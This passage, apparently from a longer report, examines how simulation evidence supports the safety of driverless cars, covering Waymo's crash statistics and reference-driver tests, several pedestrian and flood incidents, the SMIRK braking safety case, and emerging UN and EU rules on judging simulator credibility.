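In the three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. In the four less severe ones, another driver turned left across the Waymo car's path, and the car's braking reduced the impact speed by 19% to 66%.

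The perfect score for initiators was relatively easy to achieve, because the real initiators had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned into gaps that were too small. A car that stops at red lights avoids the first kind of crash, and so does a sober, attentive driver. The responder cases are harder, although the software avoided 20 of those 32 crashes without hard braking or swerving.

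The software also received simulated sensor data. Scanlon and colleagues modelled the range, field of view and delay of the sensors, and took buildings and trees from a 3D map. But they generally didn't know what other traffic was nearby. If a van hid the turning car in the real crash but is missing from the simulation, the software gets an easier test than the human did. Claims Journal (2021) reports another caveat from the study, that people may misread an automated car or react to it differently.

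### Measuring the car against an attentive driver

Waymo's collision-avoidance tests use a reference driver, a model of a person who is sober and watching the road when the danger appears. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It sets a higher standard than people involved in fatal crashes, and no real driver meets it all the time, because everyone sometimes looks away. In the responder role in reconstructed fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk.

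The model's response time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent:

response time = a + b · ramp-up time

The ramp-up time runs from the start to the end of the surprising event. It is shorter when a car swerves out abruptly than when it drifts across gradually. Waymo makes the reference driver respond faster or slower by changing a, and uses a faster-responding driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles. The model simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best result, whereas a human has to choose without knowing how each option will turn out.

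Before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo ran more than 13,000 scenarios in which another road user causes the danger. It sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, its software had to avoid at least as many collisions as NIEON, and at least as many impacts with a high risk of serious injury. Judging each group separately keeps good results with vehicles from hiding bad ones with pedestrians. Waymo reports that the software met these criteria, but the paper gives no collision counts, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

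Comparing the automated driver with a reference driver solves much of the problem of crashes that nobody could avoid. If a pedestrian jumps out one metre ahead, both drivers hit the pedestrian and the comparison is unaffected. Waymo also tests whether each group contains scenarios of useful difficulty by running the reference driver model with several response times and checking that the slower versions crash significantly more often. However, the scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur in traffic, so the result is not a crash rate.

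The simulator includes processing delays, which a simulator in synchronous mode leaves out unless the tester adds them. Waymo sets each software module's simulated delay to the 95th percentile of its delays on the road. Most of the scenarios use sensor data recorded on a test track, so the perception software receives realistic noise.

Waymo also repeats about 70 scenarios on a track before each new launch, with soft mannequins as pedestrians and cyclists. It requires at least as many collisions in simulation as on the track. In most runs, the simulated car must also be level with or ahead of the real one at any moment, meaning it brakes no earlier. These requirements are sensibly cautious, but, as in the model-car tests, similar totals can hide disagreements about individual runs, including runs that the simulator wrongly predicts will be safe. The check also leaves out collisions with other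 vehicles, which make up 52% of the scenarios, because only soft targets are safe to hit.

When a human test driver takes over during road testing, Waymo simulates what the car would have done otherwise. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that Waymo compares the car's simulated path with the recorded paths of other road users and simulates their reactions if necessary. Kusano and colleagues reviewed 419 collisions from such simulations and found that 106 of them (25%) had no counterpart in Waymo's scenario collection. In 46 of the 106, a vehicle had left a parking space or driveway in a way nobody had anticipated. Waymo then added new scenarios. Smaller collections probably miss more, because Waymo missed a quarter of these events even with more than ten years of road testing.

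Researchers also disagree about what a reference driver should be. *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) criticises rule-based models for handling only one to three road users at a time, and proposes a network trained on large amounts of human driving. Such a network could handle busier scenes, but unless its developers filter the training data, it will also imitate people who follow too closely or glance at their phones, and so will not represent a careful driver.

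### How often Waymo's cars crash

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) provides the newest independent crash rates, covering 2021 to 2024. It is a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers.

Operators have to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Until 2025 this included very minor contacts, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. To make the numbers comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a rate. Its cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver.

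The table gives crashes per million miles, excluding motorways.

| City | Waymo, all crashes | Humans, all crashes | Waymo, injury crashes | Humans, injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.31 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.39 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Total | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The result for Austin comes from just two crashes.

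Waymo's advantage over human drivers looks much smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%), but much of that difference probably comes from police records, and Streetsblog USA (2026) also suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain it. Human drivers had nearly the same rate of injury crashes in both cities, but only about half as many total recorded crashes in San Francisco, so many minor crashes there may not have been recorded. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix.

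As the road-mile calculation showed, fifty million miles is far too few to compare deaths. At the human rate in these areas, a fleet would be involved in only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance. The data on cyclists are also limited. Waymo had three crashes involving cyclists, a rate 19% above the human one, but the confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times that rate.

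*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two of Waymo's own studies, both led by Kusano, that support the same conclusion. Across 7.1 million miles, the fleet had 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than the human benchmark. In a later comparison across 56.7 million miles, the reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

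Insurance claims provide another check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

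### Disputes about the human benchmark

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA called this bar "way too low" in a headline. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare self-driving cars either with how people actually drive or with how well they could drive. The average seems right for asking whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce crashes. It is too lenient for deciding whether the software is good enough, since a car could beat the average while making mistakes that no attentive person would.

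Another reason injury rates are lower for driverless cars is that they often travel empty. Waymo's cars were empty in 31 of their 64 crashes. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between crashes of driverless and human-driven vehicles. Putting fewer people in danger is a benefit, but it doesn't mean that the software drives better, and extra traffic from empty cars could cancel out that benefit.

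Other biases make driverless cars look worse. Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed towing and 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Companies tow a car that can't resume automated driving, even if the damage is slight. When Jang treated every towed crash as severe, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers. No severe reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle.

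Operators write the crash descriptions, which could affect who appears to be at fault. Jang had a language model read them. Data on damaged areas showed that the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in 26 cases, but the model recognised this in only 7. Jang therefore used the damage data for rear-end crashes. Automated vehicles struck another vehicle from behind about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

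Automated vehicles have a different mix of crashes from human drivers, which matters for simulation. Compared with human drivers' crashes, the share involving a turn across another vehicle's path was less than half as large, and the share involving a single vehicle was at most 56% as large. The result for turns is less certain because Jang's language model identified them from the descriptions. A tester who replays only human crashes will spend a lot of time on mistakes that automated vehicles rarely make, and may miss others that they do make. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that human crashes may not represent those of a large automated fleet.

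### How much credit simulation deserves

Simulation is only one contributor to the fleet's record, which also depends on the sensors, the software, the maps, years of driving with a human at the wheel, remote assistance, and decisions about where and when the cars may operate. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) rejects the idea that either simulation or real driving alone can show that a car is ready.

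Measuring directly how much simulation contributes to a fleet's safety would require developing a second fleet without it. Checking the simulator's predictions is more practical. Waymo already uses "simulated deployments" to estimate its software's collision rate, and it could publish an estimate before each release and then compare it with the actual rate. Its fleet had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, a difference of about 29 million miles. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, the fleet would have about 38 crashes over that distance, enough to measure the rate to within roughly a third. An accurate forecast would be much better evidence for the simulator than a low crash rate, because a fleet can be safe even if its simulator is poor.

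A serious crash doesn't discredit simulation either. The developers may never have simulated the situation, they may have simulated it wrongly, or the problem may lie elsewhere. Determining which requires knowing what they tested before the crash, and companies seldom publish those details.

### Three collisions with pedestrians

In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The test driver on board was not watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, each time discarding the history it needed to predict her path. The system was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

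Uber later ran revised software on the sensor data from the crash. In this simulation, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, when the car was about 88 metres away, and started braking soon afterwards. A car travelling at 44 mph can stop in about 24 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², so it would have had plenty of room. This is good evidence that Uber had fixed the fault in that scene, but much weaker evidence that the software would respond correctly to other people crossing other roads, because the engineers knew which scene it had to pass.

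The NTSB found that the design of Uber's system left out jaywalkers. Its findings don't establish whether Uber's simulations also left them out, though they may well have, since engineers rarely test for something they haven't considered.

In the Cruise crash in San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her as well. The car stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. According to Cruise's recall report, the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further, and that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down both companies' programmes.

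Many simulated tests could not have revealed this fault because they score only the first impact. Scanlon and colleagues, for example, calculated a crash's severity from the first collision. A tester using that rule would have recorded how hard the Cruise car hit the pedestrian but missed what it did next. The known fault lies in how the software interpreted the impact, which does not show whether Cruise had ever simulated a person under the car or whether its simulator could have done so.

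In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the NTSB opened an investigation. Waymo said that the child ran out from behind a tall parked vehicle and that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. Using its own model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

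If the model is right, the car reacted much better than an attentive person would have. But the comparison, like a stopping-distance filter, takes the car's approach speed as given. At constant deceleration, a car that slows from 17 to 6 mph could have stopped completely in the same distance from 16 mph. A driver who had slowed slightly more for the school and the parked vehicles could therefore have avoided the child if they reacted as quickly as the Waymo car. A driver with slower reactions would have had to slow down more.

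Waymo's simulations almost certainly included this kind of situation, since by 2022 its scenario collection already had pedestrians stepping out from behind parked and double-parked vehicles. It is unknown whether the simulations modelled such encounters wrongly. Waymo's test criteria may matter more, because a car that matches an attentive driver's reactions could meet them and still hit a child.

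### A flooded road and closed motorway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted, the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio and that the flood swept the car away.

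Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, it restricted driving when and where faster roads were more likely to flood. In early May it was still developing a permanent remedy, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing that remedy.

The software had detected the water, so the car's response was at fault. Waymo's world model could already generate pictures of flooded streets, but, as with generated snow, pictures alone are not enough to test that response. If the vehicle dynamics model leaves out the force of moving water and the test oracle checks only for collisions, a simulated car that drives slowly into a flood will come out the other side and pass. The test would then create false confidence, but no evidence shows that this happened at Waymo.

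NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes a second recall, of 3,871 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones on motorways. In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to improve the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again and began updating the software in June.

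The report gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. These faults need different tests. A picture of cones and signs may be enough to reveal a recognition failure. The priority error may appear only when a closure and another hazard occur together, so a tester who simulates them separately could miss it.

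Cars with the same software can all fail in the same way when they meet the same situation, as seven cars did on one day. The usual confidence intervals for fleet statistics don't account for this, because they treat crashes as independent. The IIHS rates don't cover this risk on motorways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use motorways during the years studied.

Neither recall report mentions simulation, and both leave the description of the cause blank. They don't show whether Waymo's simulations lacked these situations, modelled them wrongly or had nothing to do with the failures. Waymo could investigate by rebuilding the scenes of 18 May in its simulator and running the software the cars used that day. If the simulated cars stay out of the closed lanes, the simulator probably models something wrongly. If they drive in, the simulator can reproduce the fault, and Waymo can check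 whether its earlier tests included anything similar and, if so, whether the software passed.

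## Safety cases and approval rules for simulation evidence

In a safety case, a company writes down what it tested and what it thinks the results show, which lets outsiders judge its simulations much better. The company makes a claim about the system, splits it into smaller claims that are each narrow enough to test, and explains why the test results support them. Regulators are starting to require safety cases for self-driving cars, along with evidence that the simulator is credible.

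### A pedestrian brake argued safe in simulation

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the neural networks in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system that exists only in the Pro-SiVIC simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks whether the object resembles the training images, using the same reconstruction method as the automated validators described earlier. If it does, the car brakes as hard as it can; otherwise, SMIRK ignores the object.

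SMIRK has a safety cage because unnecessary braking is also dangerous. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the driver can still brake, but can do nothing if the car suddenly brakes for a traffic cone.

SMIRK's operational design domain, the conditions in which its developers intend it to work, is limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed. Even for this narrow domain, the safety case took 34 items of evidence and argument, which Borg and colleagues organised with AMLAS, a University of York method for machine-learning safety cases.

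### One claim, followed down to its test data

The safety case's main claim is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" part requires the camera software to identify every pedestrian the radar warns about. A narrower requirement limits repeated misses. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, which cover half a second, the software may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.

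The evidence for this is synthetic pictures. Pro-SiVIC's catalogue contained eight suitable human figures, and the researchers moved each of them through 616 scenes in front of a stationary car. They trained the detector on three figures and tested it on two others during development. They kept the last three (a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker) for a final check, led by engineers who had not helped build the network.

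| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the last row doesn't support this. The written requirement allows 1% of sequences to fail, while the test used a limit of 3%. SMIRK's result with the safety cage was 2.3%, which meets only the 3% limit. Either limit might be defensible, but a safety case should use the same limit in the requirement and the test.

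The safety cage caused most of these misses. It added 2,762 missed pedestrians, all within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of these misses were images of the construction worker. His work clothes may have looked too different from anything in the training images. Such misses could be serious in closed loop, because once the safety cage has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the run. The car avoided the worker in all four of the main closed-loop scenarios that included him, but this is a small sample.

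### Two collisions that counted as passes

For the closed-loop tests, the researchers reduced 2,430 combinations of settings to 25 pedestrian scenarios that covered every pair of values. They then repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10%. The car would have hit the pedestrian in every scenario if it had not braked.

SMIRK braked in all 25 original scenarios but still hit the pedestrian in two. Both runs counted as passes because the oracle checked only whether emergency braking had started. In one of them, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before impact, which would greatly reduce the pedestrian's injuries.

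In the other, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car's speed fell only from 16 m/s to 15.99. If the pedestrian ran at 3 m/s and the car braked at 8 m/s² from the start, the car would have slowed to about 3.4 m/s before reaching the pedestrian, so the brakes must have come on very late or hardly worked. Borg and colleagues report no delay between the radar's warning and the braking, but that excludes any time the radar took to issue the warning. An oracle that also required a minimum reduction in speed would have flagged this run.

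### Where the argument stops short of real roads

Borg and colleagues say nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. SMIRK's safety case is useful partly because it shows which steps would fail on a real road.

The researchers took the list of pedestrians in the operational design domain from the simulator's catalogue, so the claim that the pictures cover every type of pedestrian in the domain is true by definition. It provides no evidence about people who are missing from the catalogue. The requirements also cover only upright people, which excludes the sitting children whom other detectors tended to miss.

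The evidence that the system avoids false braking is even narrower. The tests checked whether the safety cage rejected spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, but included no deer or plastic bags. Borg and colleagues point out that their simulated scenes contain only scripted objects, whereas recordings of real roads contain many unplanned ones. They also gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and acknowledge that more detailed signatures might have changed the results.

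Another simulator might give different results. Borg's earlier study ran identical scenarios in Pro-SiVIC and a second simulator and found different safety violations.

A safety case for a real car would need better data and an additional claim that passing a test in the simulator predicts passing it on the road. SMIRK didn't need this claim because it runs only in a simulator. The claim needs its own evidence, which regulators examine in a credibility assessment.

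### Judging whether a simulator is credible

The main international guidelines are the New Assessment/Test Method for Automated Driving (NATM), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum also includes countries outside Europe. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) takes a similar approach for fully automated vehicles and includes criteria for judging results from "virtual toolchains". A toolchain is the simulator plus the models, data and other software that the manufacturer uses with it.

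The assessment covers five subjects. For the emergency stop from 50 km/h described earlier, they would work roughly like this:

1. **Intended use.** The manufacturer describes what it will use the toolchain for, which assumptions it makes and how serious an error would be. If the intended use is emergency stops on dry asphalt, a simulated stop on snow doesn't count.
2. **Staff and data management.** The manufacturer documents the team's experience, the software versions and the source of the input data. If somebody changes the tyre model after validation, the old comparison with a real car may no longer apply.
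3. **Verification.** Engineers check that the software solves its equations correctly. For example, they can halve the time step and see whether the stopping distance changes.
4. **Validation.** They compare simulated stops with physical ones, using a stated measure and a stated tolerance. A simulator can pass verification and fail here, because it may solve the wrong equations perfectly.
5. **Uncertainty.** They estimate how much errors in the data, the parameters and the structure of the model could change the result. If the friction coefficient lies somewhere between 0.75 and 0.85, the car stops in 11.6 to 13.1 metres. With a pedestrian 13 metres ahead, the simulation can't settle whether the car passes.

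The manufacturer does most of this work and the approval authority reviews it, so the authority needs staff who can recognise a badly chosen measure or tolerance.

### Which tests may be virtual

The new UN rules do not let a manufacturer rely on simulation alone. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary from a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the global technical regulation requires virtual, track and real-world testing, a safety case, and monitoring after the cars go on sale. The tests that validate the simulation toolchain must also be physical, because validation requires independent results to compare it with.

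Assessors also run confirmatory tests, which are spot checks of the manufacturer's claims. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of the draft rules. It would allow these tests to be virtual too, as long as they are within the toolchain's scope and capability. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the scenarios would vary with the driving system, its operational design domain and its safety case. A June proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to document each toolchain's scope and limitations.

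Virtual confirmatory tests are convenient but seem a poor use of an independent assessor, because running them on the manufacturer's own toolchain would repeat any mistake in the original tests. The assessor would learn much more by taking a random selection of the tests the vehicle passed in simulation and repeating them on a track.

The EU's newest test scenarios are for automated valet parking. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), testers place an object in the car's path, for instance behind a curve or on a ramp, and check that the car stops. Testers also have an object cross in front of the moving car, sometimes from a hidden position. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for more scenarios.

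Parking is a sensible place to start because the speed limit is 30 km/h, and errors in the simulated car matter less at low speed, at least for braking. Reducing the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.7 adds about 0.6 metres to the stopping distance at 30 km/h, compared with 1.8 metres at 50 km/h.

However, the rules have a weakness similar to SMIRK's. They define the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect, and the manufacturer specifies its size. If the system can't detect a crawling toddler, a test with the smallest relevant object won't reveal this. The regulation also requires the car to avoid all collisions with road users in its path, so an authority would have good grounds to ask for a test with a toddler-sized dummy.

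### The rules in October 2026

In June 2026, the UNECE forum approved two regulations that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Neither is law in every country.

UN Regulation No. 185 is a draft for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) sent it to these countries on 30 July. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. It would then apply in the EU, the UK and Japan, except in any that opts out.

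The other is the global technical regulation, which countries must turn into national rules. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so no federal authority approves a simulator before a car goes on sale. At a UNECE meeting in January, the American representative said her country would publish the draft for public comment. China's representative described a national regulation based on the same draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. It will probably include some form of credibility assessment.

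EU Regulation 2022/1426, which already applies, generally limits fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The March 2026 amendment begins to lift that limit, starting with valet parking. Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if the vehicle is more dangerous than a manually driven one in comparable service and situations. A manufacturer that uses simulation to show that its vehicle meets this standard therefore needs a credible estimate of the risk for human drivers as well as for its own car.

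The United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible, also covers simulation. It has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### What the industry standards add

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector that works as designed but doesn't recognise a child on the ground. Borg and colleagues explain that developers following the standard test known dangerous scenarios, look for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk. Simulation suits the known scenarios better than the unknown ones.

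ISO 34502 describes how to build a set of test scenarios from things that can disturb a car's perception, its interaction with traffic or its control of its own motion. Its benchmark is what a competent, careful driver could foresee and prevent. UL 4600, an American standard, lists what a safety case for an autonomous product should address, including whether the simulations are valid. Neither standard gives a general numerical limit on how far a simulator may differ from reality.

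### Does each claim need its own numerical limit?

The UN rules don't give such a figure either. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft is built around the safety case and does not prescribe a single performance metric. This makes sense because a tolerance that suits a parking system would be useless for a motorway truck, and manufacturers could tune a simulator to meet a fixed number on the official test manoeuvres. General criteria also cover things a number can't measure, such as whether anyone tracked software versions.

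Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that a simulation toolchain can have competent staff, thorough documentation and careful validation, and still be too inaccurate for the claim it supports. They therefore call for evaluation specific to each claim.

SMIRK's results support this view. In one scenario, the car started at 15 m/s and came within about a metre of the pedestrian. In another, it started at 12.9 m/s and never came closer than 36 metres. A simulator that can be wrong by two metres is accurate enough for the second scenario but not for the first, where an extra brake delay of 0.07 seconds could cause a collision.

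The safety claim should determine how much simulator error is acceptable. A manufacturer could find the passed scenario with the smallest margin among those its argument relies on, and show that the simulator's error, including its uncertainty, is smaller than that margin. It would test scenarios with smaller margins on a track. This takes little extra work, because the credibility assessment already requires a measure, a tolerance and an estimate of uncertainty, and the manufacturer only has to relate them to the pass or fail results.

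Claims about crash rates are harder to support, because showing that the false confidence rate is low enough could take more than a million physical encounters. No authority can reasonably require that many before approval, which is the best argument for the UN's emphasis on monitoring cars after they go on sale. The FIA, which represents motoring clubs, is similarly cautious in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, calling the rules a beginning rather than "definitive validation" of the technology.

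Regulators could still ask for limits on individual claims without rewriting the regulations. UNECE is preparing a guidance document on how manufacturers should provide evidence, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the forum's November meeting. The document would be a good place to ask manufacturers how large an error each simulated pass could tolerate.
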